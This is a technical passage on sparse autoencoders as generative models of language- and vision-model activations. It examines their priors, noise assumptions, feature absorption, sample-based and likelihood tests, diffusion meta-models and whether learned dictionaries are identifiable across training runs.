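The table gives the spatial part of the penalty for one latent of size 1. It assumes a large grid in which each patch has eight neighbours, all with weight 1, so κ is about 12.

| Where the latent is active | In the smooth part | In the innovation |
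|---|---|---|
| One isolated patch | 4μ | 2μ |
| Each patch inside a large region | 0 | 6μ |

If λ_S and λ_R are equal, large regions go to the smooth part and isolated patches to the innovation. With four neighbours instead of eight, κ is about 8, and an isolated patch adds 2μ in either part. The choice of neighbourhood therefore affects whether the prior ever favours the innovation over the smooth part.

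Their Spatial SAE replaces the search for the best codes with an encoder, which departs from the model in two ways. It computes a patch's smooth code sᵢ only from the neighbouring patches, although under the prior the patch's own activation is also evidence about sᵢ. It also divides the dictionary between the two parts, so a concept that appears both in regions and in isolated patches needs two columns.

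Mencattini and colleagues tested the Spatial SAE on synthetic 16-by-16 grids with known concepts, made by a procedure that resembles the prior without sampling from it. For each of four autoencoder types, they ran 300 matched comparisons between the spatial and standard versions. The spatial version matched the true concepts better in all 300 for TopK and BatchTopK, about 296 for JumpReLU and about 257 for ReLU. It reconstructed better in every JumpReLU comparison and worse in all the others. To separate the effect of the prior from that of the new architecture, they also trained the two-part model with μ = 0. Compared with this model, adding the spatial terms improved the detection of active concepts (F1) in every setting, by up to 6.9 percentage points.

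On DINOv2 activations, the best TopK latent for each labelled object class reached 65.4% of the F1 of a supervised linear classifier, up from 57.5%. The standard autoencoder reconstructed the activations better, with explained variance higher by 0.11 for patterns that vary slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that vary quickly. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts are mostly found in the slowly varying patterns. But their reference labels are areas of an image, which favours smooth latents, and the quickly varying patterns include edges and small objects that a network may well use.

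### Correlated codes under an independent prior

Codes can be correlated even when the prior is independent. Under the standard model, the codes for different tokens are independent given the activations, p(Z|X) = Πₜ p(zₜ|xₜ), but over a whole corpus they can be as correlated as the activations are. If a feature is present on ten tokens in a row, a good encoder will activate its latent on all ten. The sparsity penalty is the same as for ten scattered tokens, because it is a sum over tokens and does not depend on their order. Within a single token, the latents are dependent even in the posterior, because latents with overlapping decoder columns can account for the same part of the activation.

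This weakens the argument that standard autoencoders lose temporal structure because of their prior. The prior ignores correlation but does not penalize it, and ignoring it matters most when the evidence from a single token is weak.

Suppose a latent is active on one token in 256 and, once active, stays active at the next token with probability 0.9. With the noise and slab used before (σ = 0.1, β = 1) and an independent prior, the latent is more likely active than not when the activation's component along its column exceeds 0.38. The correct threshold is about zero if the latent was active at the previous token and 0.44 if it was inactive. A standard autoencoder would therefore miss weak continuations and accept too many isolated false alarms. A larger feature-to-noise ratio would make both errors rarer.

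Dictionary learning loses information as well. MAP training gives the same loss for any ordering of the corpus, so the order cannot help it choose between dictionaries. An extreme case has two independent latents with standard normal distributions and perpendicular unit columns in two dimensions. The activations look the same from every angle, and any rotated pair of columns fits them equally well. But if one latent has a correlation of 0.9 between successive tokens and the other 0.1, the covariance between xₜ and xₜ₊₁ is

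W diag(0.9, 0.1) Wᵀ

and its eigenvectors are the true columns. Sparse latents leave more evidence in single activations than normal ones do, so they depend less on this help.

The difference is much larger for the likelihood. If all 16,384 latents behave like the one in the example, independently of each other, specifying which latents are active takes an average of 419 nats per token under an independent prior and 77 under a prior that accounts for persistence. A comparison of log p(x) could therefore decisively reject the independent model even if its encoder found nearly the right codes.

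### Parent and child concepts

Dependence between latents at the same token can change the dictionary. Suppose a network represents "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), and "dog" is present only when "animal" is. An animal that isn't a dog gives the activation (1, 0), and a dog gives (1, 1).

| Activation | True columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Columns (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Another animal, (1, 0) | latents (1, 0), sum 1 | latents (1, 0), sum 1 |
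| A dog, (1, 1) | latents (1, 1), sum 2 | latents (0, 1.41), sum 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, but the second has a lower L1 penalty whenever a dog is present. Its "dog" column has absorbed the "animal" direction, and its "animal" latent does not activate on dogs. Someone who labelled that latent from its strongest examples would call it an animal detector and would not expect it to miss dogs. This failure is called feature absorption, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* as competition between nested features.

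The penalty falls as the child's column tilts towards the parent's, until the column points along the sum of the two. Absorption also lowers the penalty when the strengths differ. If "animal" has strength a and "dog" has strength c, with a at least as large as c, the true columns give a penalty of a + c and the absorbing ones a + 0.41c. When a is larger than c, the "animal" latent is still active on dogs, but too weakly, at a − c instead of a. An L0 penalty encourages absorption less, because both dictionaries use two latents unless a and c are equal.

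The independence assumption causes this absorption, because it implies that "animal" and "dog" occur together only by chance. Absorption is not a side effect of using the MAP estimate, since maximum likelihood would favour it even more strongly. With little noise, the exact log p(x) under an exponential prior also includes −log|det W|, which is 0 for the true columns and 0.35 for the absorbing ones.

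A tree prior removes this assumption by allowing a child latent to be active only when its parent is. Suppose 10% of tokens concern an animal and half of these concern a dog. With independent latents, specifying the support takes 0.52 nats per token for the true dictionary and 0.40 for the absorbing one. With a tree prior, the support takes 0.39 nats for the true dictionary, so absorption no longer shortens its description.

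How well a tree penalty prevents absorption depends on its form. One version adds the length of the pair (z_parent, z_child) to the size of the child. For the dog activation, this penalty is 2.41 with the true columns, 2.83 with the fully absorbing ones, and 2.30 with a partial tilt of 17°, so it reduces absorption without eliminating it. A prior on the supports alone avoids this problem because it does not depend on the latents' sizes.

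### The wrong number of active latents

TopK has no L1 penalty, but its fixed k can produce similar errors. For example, suppose two perpendicular concepts, A and B, have strength 1 whenever they are present. A third of the activations contain only A, a third only B, and a third both. With two latents and k = 2, the true columns reconstruct every activation exactly, but with k = 1 they lose one concept whenever both are present, which leaves an average squared error of 0.33.

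If the first column stays on A and the second leans 32° from B towards A, the second latent can be used for both B alone and the pair, and the average error falls to 0.13. Training on squared error would therefore lead to a mixed column instead of the true one. The result of Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello in the last section predicts this kind of mixing when concepts often occur together. A third latent would allow perfect reconstruction at k = 1, but it would represent the combination of A and B, which is not a separate concept.

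Setting k too high causes a different problem. If A and B never occur together but k = 2, the true columns have zero error, but so does any pair of columns spread slightly further apart. For example, if each column moves 10° away from the other, non-negative latents can still reconstruct both concepts. Squared error therefore can't distinguish the true dictionary from these alternatives. An autoencoder with low error may have mixed columns because k was too small, or arbitrary ones because it was too large. BatchTopK and the L0 penalty let the number of active latents vary between activations, but someone must still choose the average number for BatchTopK or the weight of the L0 penalty.

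### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. The day of the week, for example, could be an angle in a plane, with the distance from the origin showing how strongly it is present. An autoencoder with one active latent for this concept has to divide the plane into sectors. It loses on average 5.0% of the squared length with 8 evenly spaced columns, 1.3% with 16, and 0.3% with 32. Neighbouring days may then activate different latents, although the network represents them close together.

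Lubana and colleagues prove a general version. If the activations near a point fill a smooth surface of more than K dimensions, an autoencoder with K active latents can reconstruct them with low error only by switching to different latents within that neighbourhood, because a fixed set of K latents can only produce a flat region of K dimensions. Using more latents solves the reconstruction problem. For example, three columns 120° apart can build every point in the plane from at most two latents. But no single latent then represents the day, and an independent prior does not describe how the three vary together.

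Sparsity can also suppress a concept with many dimensions even when the dictionary is perfect. Ma and colleagues model an activation from a chain of reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and g is Gaussian variation spread over k − 1 other perpendicular directions, with an average squared length of one. They prove that the energy an L1 code recovers from the varying part is at most

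b² · 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/2b

where φ is the standard normal density. The soft threshold explains why. Each coordinate of the varying part becomes smaller as k grows, while the threshold stays at λ/2.

For a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue keeps 56% of its energy. The exact expected share for the varying part, which lies below their bound, depends on the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions of the varying part | Energy kept |
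|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 1.2% |

A latent that appears to detect reasoning might therefore detect only the cue. Ma and colleagues looked for this in 22 combinations of language model, layer and dataset. In each, they selected the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text. For each latent, they took a few of the words that activated it most strongly and inserted them into non-reasoning text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. These results fit the theorem but do not test it, since the selected latents could depend on cue words for other reasons, including the selection method.

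A group prior is better suited to such concepts. It assigns several latents to one concept and makes their joint density depend only on their combined length:

p(z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ exp(−β √(z₁² + … + zₙ²))

If the latents can take negative values, all directions within the group are then equally probable, so the penalty does not favour particular days of the week. In the reasoning example, applying the same λ to the length of the whole 64-dimensional group would preserve about 56% of its energy, the same fraction as for the cue. A real application would need a higher threshold for larger groups, because noise also accumulates over dimensions. The block autoencoders in *Structuring Sparsity* are a related design.

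### Choosing a dependent prior

A Gaussian prior with a full covariance matrix Σ allows correlations between latents, but with a linear decoder it adds nothing to the generative model. The activation has covariance WΣWᵀ + σ²I, and an independent, unit-variance Gaussian prior with the dictionary WΣ^½ gives the same distribution. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether the latents are correlated or the columns overlap. If the full-covariance prior improves results in practice, the improvement must come from the approximate posterior, constraints on the columns or the training process, not from a better p(x).

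Sparse priors do not have this freedom, because mixing sparse latents generally makes them less sparse. It is therefore more useful to model dependence through the supports (which latents are nonzero), as a tree prior does, or through groups of latents. The Dirichlet prior in Girrbach and Akata's topic model also makes latents dependent, but through their shares of a total. Researchers have to specify the tree or groups, or learn them along with the dictionary. Most pairs of rare latents do not occur together often enough to estimate their dependence reliably.

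Dependence across time and space is easier to model because the order of the tokens and the positions of the patches are known in advance. This may be why the most developed alternatives model these kinds of dependence. The results for language models come from Lubana and colleagues' temporal split, while those for the spatial prior and the block autoencoders come from image models. Neither the temporal nor the spatial design addresses absorption directly, since both still penalize the latents within a token or patch separately. A temporal prior could even strengthen absorption, because in a text that mentions a dog many times, a latent that combines "dog" and "animal" is as persistent as two separate ones.

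## The noise assumption, and testing a model by its samples

Tree, group and temporal priors change how often each code occurs, but not the noise, which is still Gaussian and independent of the latents, with the same variance σ² in every direction.

### Estimating the noise

Let r = x − x̂ be the residual, and let R be the average of ‖r‖² over the data. With the codes and the dictionary held fixed, the average negative log-likelihood is

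(d/2) log(2πσ²) + R/2σ²

This is lowest at

σ² = R/d

The maximum-likelihood noise variance is therefore the mean squared residual per dimension, which is the variational estimate without its term for the posterior's width. Substituting it back leaves (d/2) log R plus a constant, so an L1 autoencoder that learned its noise would minimise (d/2) log R + β Σⱼ fⱼ. The gradient points in the same direction as that of the ordinary loss with

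λ = 2βR/d

so λ falls as the reconstruction improves. If the squared error per dimension drops from 0.04 early in training to 0.01 later, λ drops from 0.08β to 0.02β. A lower λ lets more latents become active, which reduces the error further. With single-point codes and more latents than dimensions, this can continue until R reaches zero, the unbounded likelihood that MAP training runs into. The extra term in the variational estimate prevents this.

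A single σ² is also sensitive to a few extreme activations. Suppose one token in 1,000 has 100 times the norm of the rest, and the autoencoder leaves the same fraction of every activation unexplained. The extreme token then has 10,000 times the squared residual of an ordinary one, which makes σ², and with it λ, eleven times as large for all tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several remedies, such as removing training activations whose norm exceeds ten times the median, or dividing every activation by its norm. Dividing by the norm amounts to assuming that the noise grows in proportion to it. A generative model would then need the norm as an extra latent with its own prior, because the decoder cannot restore the scale without it.

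### Whether the residual behaves like noise

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well linear regressions can predict an activation's residual from the activation itself. They used public autoencoders for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and evaluated them on another 97,000. The regressions explained 15% to 72% of the variance of the residual vector, depending on the autoencoder, and 70% to 95% of the variance of its squared length.

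A correct noise model would produce something similar to the result for the vector, because x contains the noise, so the result is not clear evidence against the model. In a direction where Wz has variance v, the regression explains a fraction σ²/(v + σ²) of the noise. If Wz hardly varied in half of the directions, x would be almost pure noise there, and the regression would explain at least about half of the noise overall.

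Testing whether the noise depends on the latents requires predicting the residual from the latents or the reconstruction. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on one autoencoder, whose reconstruction explained half of the "nonlinear error", the part of the residual that a linear function of x does not predict. But they caution that the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction by definition. In a direction where Wz and the noise have equal variance, Wz would explain half of the nonlinear error even if the noise were independent of Wz.

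The squared length of the residual is a better test. For Gaussian noise in 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared length is only 3% of its mean. The squared length also has zero covariance with every coordinate of x, because the noise is symmetric and independent of Wz, so a linear regression on x should explain none of its variance. The regression explains 70% to 95%, so these residuals are not independent Gaussian noise of constant variance.

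Missing latents could explain the predictability. Suppose the residual is a sum of nearly perpendicular directions that the dictionary lacks, each either absent or present with a fixed strength. Each direction then adds a fixed amount to the residual's squared length when present, and a linear regression can detect which are present. Part of what the model treats as noise would then be features the autoencoder has not learned. In the middle layers, wider autoencoders with the same number of active latents did have less linearly predictable error.

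The nonlinear error, however, stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew. Engels and colleagues also kept a trained dictionary and replaced its encoder with an iterative search. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so the amortisation gap is not its main source. New autoencoders trained on each kind of error left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear error and 54% for the linear error. The difference is modest, but it is in the direction one would expect if the nonlinear error contained fewer unlearned features.

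A component spread over many dimensions would also remain in the residual. Ma and colleagues prove that a TopK code with K active latents and a perpendicular dictionary recovers a fraction of a Gaussian component in k dimensions that shrinks roughly as K log k / k. For 64 latents and 2,048 dimensions, the largest 64 coordinates contain about 20% of the squared length, leaving 80% in the residual. That remainder could look much like Gaussian noise even if the network used it, so passing a statistical test for noise would not show that a residual is unimportant.

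### Errors of equal size with different effects

The noise model gives the same probability to all errors of the same length, whatever their direction. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that errors of the same length can affect GPT-2 differently. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original, so he called the autoencoders' errors pathological.

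Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed Gurnee's measurement but questioned the comparison with random errors. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They therefore drew two vectors from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real activations and used the difference between them as the direction of the error. On about two million tokens, these errors generally changed the output about as much as the reconstruction errors did. The match varied considerably between layers but was nearly exact at layer 6. Differences between two real activations gave similar results.

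The reconstruction errors are therefore no more harmful than other errors that follow the covariance of the activations, so "pathological" no longer seems justified. But the result makes it less plausible that the reconstruction errors have equal variance in all directions, since errors of that kind affect the network much less. It does not measure the reconstruction errors' covariance directly, because errors with different covariances could change the output by the same amount.

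### Other noise models

A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix Σ is the natural generalisation. The negative log-likelihood becomes

½ rᵀΣ⁻¹r + ½ log|Σ| + constant

and the best Σ is the average of rrᵀ. With this Σ, training would minimise ½ log|Σ|, half the sum of the logarithms of the residual variances in the principal directions of Σ, so halving a small variance would be worth as much as halving a large one. Reconstructing even one direction perfectly would make the likelihood infinite, so training would need a lower limit on the variances.

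Whitening the activations is a simpler way to weight directions differently. It replaces x with C^(−½)x, where C is the covariance of the activations, so that every direction has variance one. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) points out that classical sparse coding routinely used whitening but that autoencoder training rarely does. Squared error after whitening is rᵀC⁻¹r in the original coordinates, which corresponds to noise with a covariance proportional to C. This noise model is right only if the covariance of the residuals is also proportional to C. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds a small constant to each variance before dividing, which keeps errors in nearly constant directions from dominating. The log density of a model trained on whitened data is comparable with that of a model trained on the original activations only after subtracting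 ½ log|C| from it.

Whitening could make the reconstructions less useful to the network. After whitening, an error of 10 in a direction with variance 100 counts as much as an error of 1 in a direction with variance 1. But Lee and Heimersheim's results suggest that errors in high-variance directions tend to affect the output more. A noise model can therefore describe the residuals accurately and still give little weight to the errors that affect the output most.

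With 2,048 dimensions and rank 10, a low-rank covariance, Σ = UUᵀ + σ²I, has about 20,000 parameters, compared with 2.1 million for a full covariance matrix. Noise with covariance UUᵀ is equivalent to ten extra latents with Gaussian priors, whose directions are the columns of U. These latents would be active on every token, so a low-rank noise model amounts to adding a small dense code beside the sparse one. Engels and colleagues suggest a low-rank dense channel because they found hints that an autoencoder may be unable to learn some subspaces. None of these covariances can explain why the residual's length varies so predictably between tokens, because Σ is the same for every token.

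End-to-end sparse autoencoders use a different measure of error. They run the rest of the network on the reconstruction and minimise the divergence between the original next-token probabilities, P(x), and the new ones, P(x̂). This measures what matters to the network, but it doesn't give a density over activations. Suppose that the output depends on only the first of two coordinates. An error measured from the output then gives a likelihood such as

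exp(−(x₁ − x̂₁)²/2σ²)

which is the same for every value of x₂. Its integral over the plane is infinite, so no constant can turn it into a probability density for x. In a real network, the output may change slightly in every direction, but the integral is finite only if the divergence keeps growing as x moves away from x̂.

The loss is still a likelihood for tokens. KL(P(x) ‖ P(x̂)) is the average of −log P(x̂) over tokens drawn from P(x), minus the entropy of P(x), which does not depend on the autoencoder. Minimising the divergence therefore fits a model in which the latents generate the next token through x̂, even if x̂ is far from any real activation. Lee and Heimersheim note that end-to-end autoencoders generally have a high squared error despite their low divergence. One variant also penalises reconstruction errors in later layers, which should discourage the network from reaching the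 right output through different activations in those layers.

### Comparing samples with real activations

Testing the prior and the noise separately can miss failures in how they combine. A prior predictive check tests the whole model by drawing latents from the prior, turning them into synthetic activations and comparing these with real ones. If the model is right, no statistic should reliably distinguish the two sets.

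For a trained autoencoder, the prior can come from the sparsity penalty, although the exponential prior produces nearly Gaussian samples. The prior can also be estimated from the encoder outputs, for example by giving each latent its measured frequency and distribution of values. In a correct model, the average of the posterior over all activations equals the prior, so if the encoder approximates the posterior well, its outputs should resemble draws from the prior.

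Even a statistic as simple as average cosine similarity can show that a model's samples differ from real activations. Suppose a model has 25,000 columns in random directions, all equally likely to be active, and 65 of them are active on average, with exponential values. The average cosine similarity between two draws, after subtracting b, would be about 0.001. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.42 between real activations. Much of this similarity could come from latents that are active on nearly every token, since they give all activations a common component. But a prior that assigns every latent the same frequency has no such latents.

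Giglemiani and colleagues used the network itself to compare synthetic and real activations. They took an activation at layer 1 of GPT-2 Small, at the last token of a ten-token prompt, and moved it in 100 steps of length 0.5 towards a target. At each step they measured how far the final layer's activation had moved. This distance typically rises slowly, then jumps, as if the network had switched from one interpretation to another. They recorded the step at which the distance rose fastest.

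They compared several kinds of target with real activations, using 1,000 runs for each. One kind came from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real activations. The others were sums of decoder columns that kept the values in a real code but assigned them to different latents. These were random latents, latents of similar frequency, or latents chosen to reproduce both the frequency of the strongest latent and the angles between it and the others. In a second version of the experiment, each step covered 1% of the distance to the target. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic in the table is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions for the given target and for real targets, so lower values mean a closer match.

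| Target | Fixed steps: mean step of fastest rise | KS | Relative steps: mean step of fastest rise | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 51.7 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 52.5 | 0.44 | 64.9 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55.3 | 0.19 |
| Latents of similar frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 57.1 | 0.27 |
| Latents with matched frequency and angles | 43.5 | 0.11 | 55.7 | 0.22 |

Giglemiani and colleagues conclude from the fixed steps that real activations are not just a "bag of SAE latents", because matching the angles brings the synthetic activations much closer to real ones. The relative steps weaken this conclusion. They deliberately gave the matched targets a strongest latent at a cosine similarity of about 0.42 to that of the starting activation, which places these targets closer to it. For vectors of equal length, raising the cosine similarity from 0 to 0.42 shortens the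 distance between them by 24%, so a network that switches about halfway would switch at an earlier fixed step. With relative steps, most of the advantage disappears, and random latents match real activations slightly better than either of the more careful constructions. (The paper's text ranks random latents last in this version, but its own KS values do not support that.)

The Gaussian targets were the worst in both versions. Even random combinations of decoder columns therefore capture something about real activations that the mean and covariance do not.

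A second test started from each kind of activation and moved towards a Gaussian target. GPT-2 is robust to small changes in a real activation, so the final layer's activations changed slowly at first. They changed sooner when the starting point was synthetic. Activations with matched angles did no better than Gaussian ones, and those built from latents of similar frequency did worse. Reconstruction error contributed little to the difference from real activations. This test is better evidence that the combination of latents matters, because it has no real target whose distance could bias the comparison.

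Each synthetic activation took its number of active latents and their values from a real code, so none was a draw from a prior. Because this makes the test easier to pass than a true prior predictive check, a failure is stronger evidence against a prior with independent latents. Giglemiani and colleagues did not try to reproduce which latents occur together, so a prior with realistic dependence between latents might pass. They also tested only one layer of one small model.

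### Held-out likelihood

Comparing a model's samples with real activations can only reveal differences in the statistics one chooses to compare. The average log p(x) on held-out activations does not depend on such a choice, because the true density has the highest expected log p(x) of any density. Two models can be compared on this average only if they describe the same activations in the same units.

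Importance sampling estimates p(x) by drawing S codes from a distribution q(z|x) and averaging

p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x)

Dividing by q corrects for drawing some codes more often than others. In the two-latent model with x = (2, 0.8), suppose q gives each of the four codes probability ¼. The four possible ratios are 0.010, 0.060, 0.032 and 0.002, and their average is 0.026, the exact value of p(x). The logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, but the bias shrinks with more draws. With one draw, the logarithm averages −4.33, which is the ELBO for this q. With two draws it averages −3.96, and with 100 the average is within 0.004 of the exact value, −3.65.

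The method works only if q covers every code that contributes to p(x). If q always produced (2, 0), the estimate would be 0.0151 no matter how many draws were taken. The box posterior for the L1 loss has the same problem because it never produces a code outside the box. Even with a broader q, a slight mismatch in each of thousands of latents can make the ratios vary so much that a few draws dominate the average.

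None of the sparse autoencoder studies discussed here reports an importance-sampled log p(x) for held-out language model activations, and there may be no published figure. Without one, nobody can say how much worse an autoencoder with independent latents and Gaussian noise describes activations than a model with fewer assumptions does, or whether it describes them better than a single Gaussian.

Other models have an exact likelihood. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit a mixture of factor analyzers, which divides the activation space into K Gaussian regions:

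p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

Region k has probability πₖ, a centre μₖ and ten directions of variation, given by the columns of Wₖ. The diagonal matrix Ψ adds independent noise to each coordinate. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood directly, and Shafran and colleagues used 100 million activations and up to 32,000 regions for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. All regions share Ψ, but the spread around the centre differs between regions because Wₖ does, unlike in a model with one σ². The drawback is that each activation comes from one region instead of combining features from a common dictionary.

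Normalizing flows compute an exact density by transforming Gaussian noise into activations with an invertible network f. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) gives the log density of an activation as the log density of the corresponding noise minus log|det J|, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The −log|det W| term in the ICA formula comes from the same change of variables with a linear f. An invertible f requires as many latents as activation dimensions, so a flow cannot have an overcomplete dictionary.

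### A diffusion model of activations

The most ambitious attempt to model activations without a dictionary is a diffusion model. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained such models, which they call generative latent priors, on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model with either one or eight billion parameters. Training mixes an activation x with Gaussian noise ε in a random proportion t:

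xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε

A network learns to predict ε − x, the direction from activation to noise, from xₜ and t. Generating an activation means starting from pure noise at t = 1 and following the predicted direction backwards in small steps to t = 0. The best prediction of ε from xₜ is −t times the score of the noisy activations, so the network is a denoising autoencoder trained at every noise level instead of one.

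Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance. For sets with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances C₁ and C₂, it is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

| | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Smallest diffusion model | 0.68 | 5.93 |
| Largest diffusion model | 0.53 | (one model only) |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

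Luo and colleagues describe the samples as nearly indistinguishable from real activations, and plots of the first two principal components support this. But the Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances, so a single Gaussian matching them would score about as well as real activations, although GPT-2 responded to such Gaussian vectors quite differently from real ones. The distance for the 8B model is also more than twice that between two sets of real activations.

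The comparison puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage because its reconstructions leave out the model's noise term. If the residual is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, the covariance of real activations is the sum of the reconstruction's covariance and the residual's. Adding Gaussian noise with the residual's covariance to the reconstructions would then bring the autoencoder's distance down to about the level of real data without improving its latents.

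A test inside the language model is more informative. Luo and colleagues mixed each activation equally with noise, let the diffusion model remove the noise, and put the result back into Llama 8B. This raised the language model's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for an autoencoder's reconstructions. But the two methods may have had different amounts of information about the original activation. An equal mixture with noise can preserve up to half a bit per standardised coordinate, or 2,048 bits for 4,096 coordinates. The autoencoder has 50 active latents out of about 131,000, and recording which ones are active, plus their values at 7 bits each, takes about 1,200 bits.

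The training loss fell smoothly with computation C, measured in arithmetic operations:

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

Each 60-fold increase in computation halves the distance to the floor of 0.52. Lower loss also went with better results on steering and probing.

Steering adds a direction to an activation to change what the language model writes. Large additions often make the text incoherent, perhaps because they produce activations that the language model never encounters. Luo and colleagues added noise to the steered activation and let the diffusion model remove it. At the same level of fluency, this steered the text more strongly towards positive sentiment, three personas, and the descriptions of 500 autoencoder latents. A generative model can therefore be useful for correcting unrealistic activations even if nobody interprets its parts.

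The probing test scores the single unit that best predicts each of 113 yes-or-no properties of a text, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The diffusion model's internal units averaged 0.84 on Llama 1B and 0.87 on Llama 8B. Autoencoder latents averaged 0.70 and 0.76, and the language model's own neurons averaged 0.79 and 0.82.

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, found a similar lead for diffusion units in protein models. On the smaller of their two models, the best diffusion unit beat the best autoencoder latent on 104 of 110 annotated properties. A probe that combined up to 20 autoencoder latents matched the diffusion unit on 94 of those 104, so the autoencoder contained most of the same information, but spread over several latents. Their steering results were more limited.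 The correction made an individual activation typical again, but after several rounds of rewriting the protein sequence, the activations of the finished sequence were no more typical than without the correction.

The diffusion models of Luo and colleagues treat each token separately, as most sparse autoencoders do, so their samples carry no information about how activations change through a text. Most of the results also come from models of a single layer. A version for all 16 layers of Llama 1B reached a Fréchet distance of 0.66 on the middle layer, compared with 0.55 for a model trained on that layer alone. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a similar model that also takes a text condition, the layer and the token's position as inputs.

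Even a perfect diffusion model would not explain individual activations. Its latent variables are the d noise values from which sampling starts. Rotating that noise before sampling changes which activation each noise vector produces but not the distribution of activations, so the fit to the data gives no reason to interpret one coordinate rather than another. The units that did well in probing are intermediate results of removing noise. They have no prior, and an activation is not a sum of their contributions. An autoencoder can fail in the opposite way. Its decoder columns can match what the network represents while its prior combines them into activations the network would never produce.

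## Whether the latents of a fitted model are the network's features

Suppose that someone built a latent-variable model whose samples no test could tell apart from real activations. Concluding that its latents are the network's features would take four more premises:

- No other dictionary gives the same distribution of activations, apart from changes in the order and scale of its columns.
- Training finds this dictionary.
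- Each latent stands for something that exists apart from the model.
- The network uses that thing in its later layers.

### Different dictionaries with the same distribution

Statisticians call the first property identifiability, and models with Gaussian latents lack it. Let two latents have independent standard normal distributions, and let W have the columns (2, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying W by a 45° rotation R gives a dictionary with the columns (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). The covariance of the activations stays the same, because

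(WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Each activation therefore has the same density under both dictionaries, but the two dictionaries explain individual activations differently. The activation (2, 1) has the code (1, 1) under the first dictionary and (1.41, 0) under the second. We cannot determine from any amount of data whether it has two active latents or one.

Independent component analysis removes this ambiguity by excluding Gaussian latents. In its standard theorem, W is square and invertible and there is no noise. If the latents are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines W up to the order and scale of its columns. For example, if two Laplace latents have perpendicular unit columns, the excess kurtosis of the activations is 3 along either column but 1.5 halfway between them, so the latents of a rotated dictionary would not have Laplace distributions.

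Sparse autoencoders have more latents than dimensions, and their latents are not independent. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a theorem that allows both. It needs no prior, but it has three conditions:

- Every activation equals Wz exactly, with at most k non-zero latents.
- Two different codes with at most k active latents never give the same activation (the spark condition).
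- The data include enough examples of every possible support.

Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces all the data with at most k active latents must then be W, up to the order and scale of its columns. For k = 1, this is because every activation is a multiple of a single column, so the directions in the data are those of the columns.

For larger k, k + 1 random examples of each support are enough. With 16,384 latents and k = 64, this comes to more than 10¹⁸² activations. Fewer may be enough, because the theorem gives only a sufficient number and Hillar and Sommer think it could be improved.

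The requirement that every support occur is a more serious obstacle, because some combinations of features may never occur. For example, if "dog" appears only together with "animal", replacing the "dog" column with the sum of the two columns never requires more latents. An exactly sparse fit therefore cannot distinguish the original dictionary from the modified one, and this ambiguity underlies feature absorption. Real autoencoders also leave part of each activation unexplained, which violates the theorem's first condition.

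### Agreement between training runs

Even if the data determined the dictionary, training might not find it. One test is to repeat the training from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the same activations of the language model Pythia-160M. They paired each latent in one run with a latent in the other, and counted the pair as shared if both the encoder vectors and the decoder columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

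Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10.

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less between runs. This is evidence against the idea that each run finds a different part of a larger set of features, since larger dictionaries would then cover more of the set and overlap more. The evidence is not decisive, because the additional latents may represent rare features, and there are many of these, so different runs could learn different ones.

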